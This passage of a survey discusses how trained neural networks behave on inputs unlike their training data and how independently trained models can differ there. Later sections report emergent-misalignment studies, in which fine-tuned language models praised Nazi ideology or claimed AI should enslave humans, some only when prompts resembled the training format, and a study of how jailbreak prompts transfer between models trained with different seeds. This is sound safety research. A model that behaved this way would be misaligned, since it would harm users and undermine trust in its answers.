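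A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a small change will flip the predicted class, because units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a direction that avoids this problem:

1. Add up the frozen parts of all units with negative outgoing weights, and subtract those of all units with positive outgoing weights.
2. When ℓ is much larger than m, the frozen parts are nearly orthogonal to one another. Moving an input along the combined direction therefore raises the values entering the negative units and lowers those entering the positive units.
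3. The output falls, and a large enough move makes it negative. Moving the opposite way turns a negative output positive.

The same direction works for every input in the subspace. If a constant fraction of the directions is unused and enough units are on, the distance needed is proportional to |N(x)|. This distance can be much smaller than the input's length when d is large.

The theorem's constants are too large for it to be of much use for networks of ordinary size. With d = 784 and ℓ = 684, its condition ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d) allows at most three hidden units. If a quarter of the units are on and have the required sign, the theorem's upper limit on the length of the change is 48·|N(x)|, while an input whose coordinates are all about 1 has a length of only about 28.

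The experiments provide better evidence for realistic networks. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST images reduced to 32 principal components, and on random points from a sphere in a low-dimensional subspace. They then searched for the smallest change that would flip each of 200 predictions. When they divided the initial first-layer weights by a constant, flipping a prediction took a larger change off the subspace but nearly the same change within it. This would be expected if the off-subspace sensitivity comes from weights that training leaves at their initial values.

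Weight decay also reduces the gradient, because it shrinks the frozen parts of the weights at every step. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold for data on a curved manifold.

### Linear continuation in ReLU networks

New inputs can also lie further out along directions that the training inputs do cover. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives an example in which the data don't determine the function's values there. The function sin(x) and its Taylor polynomial of degree 9 differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, so modest noise can hide the difference. But at 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

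A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its output must eventually follow a straight line in every direction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that trained networks become linear almost immediately outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to the networks' outputs along rays from the origin explained more than 99% of the variation.

They also proved a version of this result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with infinitesimal steps. In this limit, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, training is equivalent to a form of regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. At a distance t along a ray, the slope of the network's output differs from its final value by an amount of order 1/t, so the network can't follow a quadratic or a cosine far beyond the data.

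A linear target is easier, but only if the support covers enough directions. Xu and colleagues proved that their infinitely wide network recovers a linear function everywhere, as the sample grows, if the support contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. In their experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when one input coordinate was fixed during training or some coordinates had only one sign. A ReLU network may have different slopes for positive and negative values, so it needs inputs on both sides, whereas a linear model can learn from positive values alone.

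In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained ReLU networks on a sine, a straight line and a quadratic. Beyond the training data, ordinary networks continued the trend at its edge. The outputs of networks with layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to mean zero and variance one for each input, soon levelled off. They also proved that in infinitely wide networks, a single such layer keeps the average trained output bounded on all inputs.

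Levelling off can improve predictions when it is closer to the truth than continuing the trend. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on data about proteins with a small surface area and tested them on proteins with a larger one. On the larger proteins, the networks explained 50% of the variation with layer normalization and 31% without it, although the two kinds did about equally well on the small proteins.

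Ziomek and colleagues also prove that, even with layer normalization, some networks have weights that give the lowest possible training loss but arbitrarily large outputs on other inputs. The architecture and a good fit are therefore not enough to explain the bound, which holds only for the weights that gradient descent reaches from random initialization.

With smooth activations, a single unit's behaviour can be a misleading guide to how the network extrapolates. A GELU unit is nearly zero on one side and nearly linear on the other, but incoming weights can be positive or negative, so different units can become linear on opposite sides. Consistent with this, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found that a GELU network's error grew on both sides of the data. Tanh and sigmoid units level off on both sides, so networks of them eventually approach a constant along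 every ray. According to *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025), this levelling off already happens near the edge of the training range.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the predictions of large networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction a model could make without using its input. For a classifier, that prediction assigns each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training labels.

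Kang and colleagues tested image and text models on eight datasets. They measured how unusual the new inputs were by training a small model to distinguish them from the training inputs. The easier the new inputs were to distinguish, the closer the tested models' predictions came to the constant. In models that predicted both a value and its uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty rose, so the outputs were not all simply shrinking to zero.

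The proposed explanation has two parts:

1. After training, a layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions, which contain most of the values produced by the training inputs. Unusual inputs produce values that lie largely outside these directions, so the signal becomes weaker from layer to layer.
2. The biases, which do not depend on the input, then determine most of the output. Their combined effect is close to the best constant prediction.

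Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks supported both parts. Kang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified class of deep ReLU networks, gradient descent can produce weight matrices that respond almost entirely to one direction. Their theory does not determine how far the drift will go for a given change in the inputs. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

The loss determines which constant the predictions approach. In one test, a model could name one of ten classes or abstain. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Kang and colleagues trained the model to predict these rewards. The best constant prediction was then −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the model abstained more often on unusual images. A standard classifier almost never abstained on the same images, because abstaining was never the correct label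 during training.

Linear continuation is most relevant when an input grows along a direction that the network already uses, whereas constant drift is most relevant when a high-dimensional input changes in kind but not much in size. For example, a ReLU network without biases doubles its output when the input doubles, which is linear continuation. Constant drift is more relevant when a photograph becomes a sketch or fills with noise. Ziomek and colleagues offer a related explanation, which is that with many input coordinates, the similarity measure for an infinitely wide ReLU network is nearly constant at moderate input sizes, so the predictions hardly vary there.

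Drift towards a constant is also compatible with the flipped outputs in Melamed and colleagues' work. In the example with 684 unused directions, the output changes by about 0.66 per unit of distance along the steepest unused direction, but typically by 0.025 along a random one. So random noise may have little effect even when a carefully chosen change flips the prediction.

### Prior volume as a selector

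Bayesian learning averages the predictions of all parameter settings rather than choosing one. It weights each setting by its prior probability times the probability that setting gives to the observed labels. Settings that are on-support equivalent give the same probability to any labels on the support, so more data from the support never change their relative weights. Their shares of the prior volume determine how much each contributes to predictions off the support.

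Suppose that two groups of settings fit all the data equally well, and that every other setting fits badly. The groups occupy 3% and 1% of the prior volume, so their posterior shares are 75% and 25%, however large the sample. If the first group assigns a new input a probability of 0.9 of belonging to some class and the second assigns it 0.1, the Bayesian prediction is the weighted average, 0.7.

Gradient descent can also sample from the posterior, with each run giving one sample. If the weights in the two-weight predictor have independent normal priors with variance 1, the difference w1 − w2 still has mean 0 and variance 2 after exact data on the line have fixed the sum at 3. Gradient descent doesn't change the difference either, so if the initial weights are drawn from this prior, the trained weights are a random sample from the posterior. If training starts from zero instead, every run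 ends at (1.5, 1.5), and the trained weights no longer follow the posterior distribution.

Training infinitely wide networks partly matches Bayesian inference. Ziomek and colleagues use an earlier result that the average output after training equals the average prediction of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model, but the prior of this Gaussian process generally differs from the distribution of functions that random initial weights produce.

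### A Bayesian bound for new kinds of input

The usual theorems of singular learning theory assume that all inputs come independently from one distribution. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives a bound without this assumption by adapting an argument from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical form of Bayesian prediction that averages over computer programs instead of parameter settings.

Inputs x₁, …, x_N arrive in any order and from any source, and each has a yes-or-no label drawn from the true probabilities for that input. The prior is uniform over a bounded region of parameter space, though other priors also work. The Bayesian predictor gives a probability for each label before seeing it, then updates on it. Its loss in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred.

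Choose any parameter setting w\* and any tolerance ε. Let S be the share of the prior volume occupied by settings whose log-probabilities differ from those of w\* by at most ε for every possible input and label. Then, on average over the labels,

total loss of the predictor ≤ total loss of w\* + C + Nε, where C = −log₂ S.

The proof has four steps:

1. By the rules of probability, multiplying the predictor's successive probabilities for the observed labels gives the prior average of the probability that each setting assigns to the whole list of labels.
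2. Keep only the settings within ε of w\*. All the terms are positive, so leaving out the others can only lower the average.
3. For every remaining setting, the probability of each label is at least 2^(−ε) times the probability under w\*. The average is therefore at least S·2^(−Nε) times the probability that w\* gives to the whole list.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm and average over the labels.

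Suppose w\* gives the true probabilities, C is 1,000 bits, ε is 0.001 and N is 100,000. The predictor's total excess loss over w\* is then at most 1,100 bits, or 0.011 bits per label. If the last 10,000 inputs are of a new kind, the average excess on them is at most 0.11 bits per label, even if the total excess falls entirely on those inputs.

Covering new inputs makes C larger, because S then counts only settings that match w\* on those inputs too. For example, suppose the two-weight predictor gives the log-odds of a yes, the true weights are (3, 0), and the prior on each weight is uniform between −10 and 10. If settings must match the log-odds to within 0.01 for all inputs on the line with coordinates between −1 and 1, C is about 10 bits. Requiring the same match on the whole square raises C to about 21 bits. Bushnaq notes that if some inputs will never occur, such as images above a certain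 brightness, one can leave them out of the definition of S, which may reduce C.

The corresponding volume in singular learning theory contains every setting with a small average error on the training distribution. When w\* gives the true probabilities, C is at least as large as minus the logarithm of that volume, because any setting within ε of w\* on every input and label has an average error of at most ε and so belongs to that volume too. Bushnaq expects C to be smaller. How to estimate C for real networks is an open question.

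The bound depends on the predictor continuing to update on new labels. Suppose that two equally large groups of settings agree on the training data but make confident, opposite predictions for a new kind of input. On the first such input, the Bayesian predictor gives each answer a probability of one half, so its loss is one bit. The label then shows which group is right, and the predictor updates. A predictor that stops updating after training loses one bit on every new label, or 10,000 bits over 10,000 inputs. For such a predictor, Bushnaq's argument limits the average excess loss on any single new label only to about C + Nε, which is 1,100 bits in the example above and too loose to be useful.

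Unlike Bushnaq's predictor, a network trained by gradient descent also usually makes predictions with one parameter setting rather than an average over many. Even if a good setting has a large share of the prior volume, the theorem does not show that gradient descent will reach it. The two-weight example shows that the outcome can depend entirely on the initial weights.

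## Do large trained models that match on their data differ elsewhere?

Separately trained networks that score almost the same on data like their training data can behave very differently on some new inputs and nearly the same on others. The experiments mostly compare average scores, because two large networks rarely agree on every input in the support. So some of the differences may come from inputs that are rare in the training distribution rather than absent from it.

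### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times on the same data. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights. Only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples varied.

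On new examples like the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of these examples on average, whereas they would have agreed on about 72% if their errors had been independent.

The team then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, which fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on such pairs and from 4% to 76% on another type of pair, where guessing would give 50% on either type. Accuracy was fairly consistent across copies in five of the six main categories, so most of the variation came from this one shortcut.

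Sentences that expose the shortcut are rare in ordinary text but not impossible, so this case resembles the thin cloud around the line x1 = x2 more than the line itself. Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that relied on word overlap and those that used syntax lie in separate low-loss regions of parameter space, as described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

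### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same expected loss on the training distribution, even when the architecture and training data are fixed.

They distinguish this from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged to be cancerous. The ink predicts the label in such data, so every accurate model can be expected to use it, and retraining would reproduce the defect. When the training procedure is underspecified, the defect can change from one run to the next.

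To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues train several models that differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, and check that they do equally well on held-out data. They then compare the models on stress tests, which compare accuracy between subgroups, use inputs from a shifted distribution, or change one aspect of an input to see whether the output changes. If all the models get worse by the same amount, the training data probably conflict with the intended use. A wide spread in the models' stress-test results is evidence of underspecification, which the team found in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records.

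### Newer language models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison of seeds in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in text meant to stop the model from refusing. They started with one-billion-parameter language models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They then gave each model the same safety training with two further seeds, which made 150 models. Each of these models answered each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

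For each pair of models, the middle column of the table shows how strongly their non-refusal rates correlate across prompts, after correcting for sampling noise. The last column shows how often the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked on the other, relative to how often they worked on the first.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Relative success of the best prompts |
|---|---|---|
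| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 0.931 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.919 |

Changing the pretraining seed changed the pattern of refusals far more than changing the dataset did. But two runs with a correlation of 0.811 still share about two thirds of the variation between prompts, and prompts that worked on one model usually worked on the other. The dataset mattered more for how often a model failed to refuse, accounting for about half of the variation between models in that rate.

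Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, but the new models were barely more similar to the original and to each other than models trained with different seeds were. Tiny numerical differences between runs on GPUs were apparently enough to lead training to a different solution.

Models trained with different seeds can also disagree on ordinary text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much such models' predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word) differ. Early in training, the predictions converged sharply and then diverged. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Predictions also converged more reliably for frequent tokens than for rare ones, which suggests that seeds matter most where data are scarce. *PolyPythias* (van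 der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) supports such studies with 45 additional pretraining runs, covering nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

Some behaviour hardly depends on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tests whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, comparing three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training configuration. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one percentage point of accuracy for models well above chance. But in a tenth of the combinations, the gap was at least 0.160, or about eight points. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports moderate variation between fine-tuning seeds in tests of cognitive biases, and somewhat less on a test of general knowledge.

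Models with equal accuracy can disagree on individual inputs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuned models that are both 60% accurate but whose predictions overlap on only 20% of the examples.

### When accuracy on new data follows a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that, for many image datasets, a model's accuracy on familiar data predicted its accuracy on shifted data. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to deep networks. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other after a standard transformation, the models lay close to a straight line. The relationship would be much weaker if seeds and architectures had large, unpredictable effects off the training distribution.

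| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar images from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | A newly collected version | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from other cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

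Changing the size of a CIFAR-10 model, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) reports that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which two networks agree on shifted data tends to follow the same line.

High accuracy also limits disagreement, because two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. If both are 95% accurate on the new data, they can disagree on at most 10% of it. If both are 60% accurate, the limit is 80%.

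The pattern does not hold for some shifts. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten runs of each model did not remove the spread, so the random seed cannot be the only cause.

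The two-weight predictor shows when different models' errors on old and new inputs should fall on a straight line. Let δs be a model's error in w1 + w2 and δd its error in w1 − w2. On inputs from the thin cloud, its mean squared error is δs² + 0.0001·δd². If new inputs spread ten times as widely in every direction, every model's error grows by a factor of 100, so the old and new errors lie exactly on a line. If only the spread across the line x1 = x2 grows, to a standard deviation of 1, the new error is δs² + δd², and models with the same old error can have very different new ones. For example, a model with δs = 0.1 and δd = 0 and another with δs = 0 and δd = 10 both have an error of 0.01 on the old inputs, but their errors on the new inputs are 0.01 and 100.

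Miller and colleagues' theory for normally distributed data also predicts that changes in the inputs' covariance can weaken the correlation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the true label, can together be enough to make the correlation negative. A likely reason is that a model can use such features to memorize wrong labels, which does little harm until a shift makes the features vary more.

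The results on BERT are compatible with those on images because the test sets differ. A newly collected set of photographs mostly varies in the same ways as the old one, whereas HANS consists of sentence pairs on which a shortcut and the correct rule give different answers.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on narrow data can test which solution training selects when several fit the data, because the data cover only a small part of the inputs that a language model receives. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. A model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves normally would fit these data, and so would a model that behaves badly in general.

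In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 coding tasks. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as what to do when bored. The misaligned answers included praise for Nazi ideology and the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. For GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

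Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so further training alone is not the cause. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not have it either when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent the examples suggest as well as on the code.

The size of the effect depends on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the eight questions behind the 20% figure were chosen for their interesting answers, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 240 prompts and two seeds each. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to isolate the effect of insecure code. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became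 significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three did so with only one seed, and seven with neither.

The three mixed cases are weak evidence that the seed determines the outcome. For Llama-3.1-70B, both seeds produced an increase, 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one and 2.06 with the other, though only the second was statistically significant.

### A narrow and a general solution

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, asks why training finds the general solution when a narrow one exists. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice made a model misaligned on other subjects too. To confine the bad advice to medical questions, the team had to penalize the model for changing its answers to other questions.

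They then compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions. Efficiency was the training loss a solution reached for a given size of weight change, and stability was how little the loss rose when they perturbed the weights. The general solution was better on both. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted towards the general one.

Gradient descent reaches small weight changes more easily, as in linear regression. Which changes count as small depends on the pretrained weights, so pretraining partly determines how a model behaves outside the fine-tuning data. The penalty also uses other inputs during training, so it widens the training distribution and doesn't show that the narrow data alone can select the narrow solution.

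In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution without such a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate changed during training. Across the 29 schedules counted in the conference version, no run combined a similar or lower training loss with meaningfully better behaviour on other questions. This is good evidence that training consistently favours the general solution in this setting, although the study covers only one model and one dataset.

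Results for early stopping are more mixed. In five of the seven cases of misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein found, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task without statistically significant misalignment. But in Betley and colleagues' experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, performance on the coding task was still improving when misalignment appeared, so stopping before then would leave the task partly unlearned. The two studies used different models and tests, and a checkpoint without statistically significant misalignment may still have some.

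The general solution affects some inputs more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 prompts were from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with near zero before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at the best-performing layer, so it overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt.

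The format of the data matters as well as its subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

### Can equal test performance settle how a model will behave?

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that it cannot. Their argument has four premises:

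1. Many parameter settings reach about the same low loss on the training distribution.
2. Some of these settings compute their outputs in different ways and therefore behave differently on other inputs.
3. Current methods for aligning AI systems with human intentions mostly work by changing the training data, which shapes a model's internal structure only indirectly.
4. Widely used AI systems will receive inputs unlike those in their training and tests.

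They conclude that developers need to understand how data shape a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs.

The first premise is well supported by theory and by models such as the copies of BERT. The second is true of some models and inputs, but the image experiments show that the differences can be small and predictable. The fourth depends on how people use the system, and a model whose use is restricted enough might avoid the problem. Where the first, second and fourth premises all hold, test scores alone cannot establish how the model will behave. The third premise explains why developers cannot simply choose the solution they want. The recommendation to study internal structure also assumes that researchers can read the structure well enough to predict behaviour on new inputs.

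Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that training may miss the intended solution even if it is the only one with the lowest loss. Suppose its expected loss is lower than a simpler solution's by Δℓ, but its learning coefficient is higher by Δλ. By the free-energy formula, Bayesian learning then prefers the simpler solution as long as

n/ln n < Δλ/Δℓ.

With Δλ = 100 and Δℓ = 0.001, this lasts until about 1.4 million observations. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one. But the simpler solution generalized and the complex one memorized the training data, so a preference for simplicity can also help.

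One could reply that training does not choose at random among the solutions that fit the data. The 29 learning-rate schedules all led to similar behaviour, and most grammar scores hardly depended on the seed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four small language models trained with different seeds also developed very similar large-scale internal organization, though one structure formed somewhat differently across them.

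If training is consistent, testing one model on new inputs gives evidence about other models trained the same way. Developers still have to run that test, because training can consistently find the wrong solution, as it did with the almost-nested examples in Wang and Murfet's parentheses experiment. Chang and colleagues also found that consistency between runs is far from complete for jailbreaks.

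Another objection is that trial and error has worked so far and may continue to work. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that engineers built early steam engines without much theory but needed thermodynamics once they pushed the engines to extreme pressures and temperatures. The analogy makes it plausible that trial and error will stop being enough for AI systems, but it doesn't show when that will happen.

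### Simplified descriptions of a network

Researchers who study a network's internals face the same problem when they check their description only on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on nested parentheses and code completion. They then simplified the networks' internal representations by reducing their dimension or grouping similar values, and compared the simplified networks with the originals.

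The simplified networks matched the originals more closely on inputs like the training data than on tests that required systematic generalization. Sometimes the simplified version failed where the original generalized, and sometimes it did better than the original, which is also a failure if the aim is to predict the original's behavior.

The two-weight predictor shows how this can happen. In the thin cloud, the direction (1, 1) contains 99.99% of the input variance, so a description that keeps only this direction is almost perfect there. But with weights (3, 0), the model outputs 3 on the input (1, −1), while the description predicts 0.

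A similar problem affects a popular explanation of emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied a model in which training had changed very few parameters (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*). According to Li and colleagues, Soligo's team found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had similar "misalignment directions" in their internal activity, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing such a direction can reduce misaligned behaviour.

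Li and colleagues reproduced the similarity between directions from different advice datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased misalignment. The direction is therefore specific to a family of similar datasets rather than common to misalignment in general.

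### Widening the inputs

Adding new kinds of input to the training data can remove differences between models on those inputs, if the labels are correct and the models can fit them. In the two-weight predictor, one accurate observation off the line determines the output everywhere, because it fixes w1 − w2. Large networks, however, are flexible enough to learn the right behaviour on the added inputs while keeping a different behaviour on others.

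*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows this in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions and fewer than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, as in the coding data, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

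In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the question about being bored on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on insecure code and then on harmless conversations, instead of on a mix of the two, also misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding data, even after 10,000 conversations.

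Superficial properties of the added data can make a correction look stronger than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) first found that training on about 40 examples of good financial advice reversed misalignment, and that further training on bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the team matched their lengths, training on bad advice could make the model misaligned again.

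Wider tests can reveal such behaviour, but only on the inputs they include. If 800 answers to a set of questions contain no misaligned ones, the rate for those questions is probably below 0.4%, but it could be higher for the same questions in another format. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement about mixing in harmless data to the standard test, because longer prompts substantially change the measured rate.

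It therefore helps to test models on inputs where the plausible solutions would differ, such as those in HANS, much as experimenters choose measurements that separate parameters. For fine-tuned models, the results of Li and Dubiński suggest including prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data in subject or format. Testers also need to examine the model that people will use. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates across pairs of models. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs when the safety-training seed differed, but in only 27% when the pretraining seed differed.
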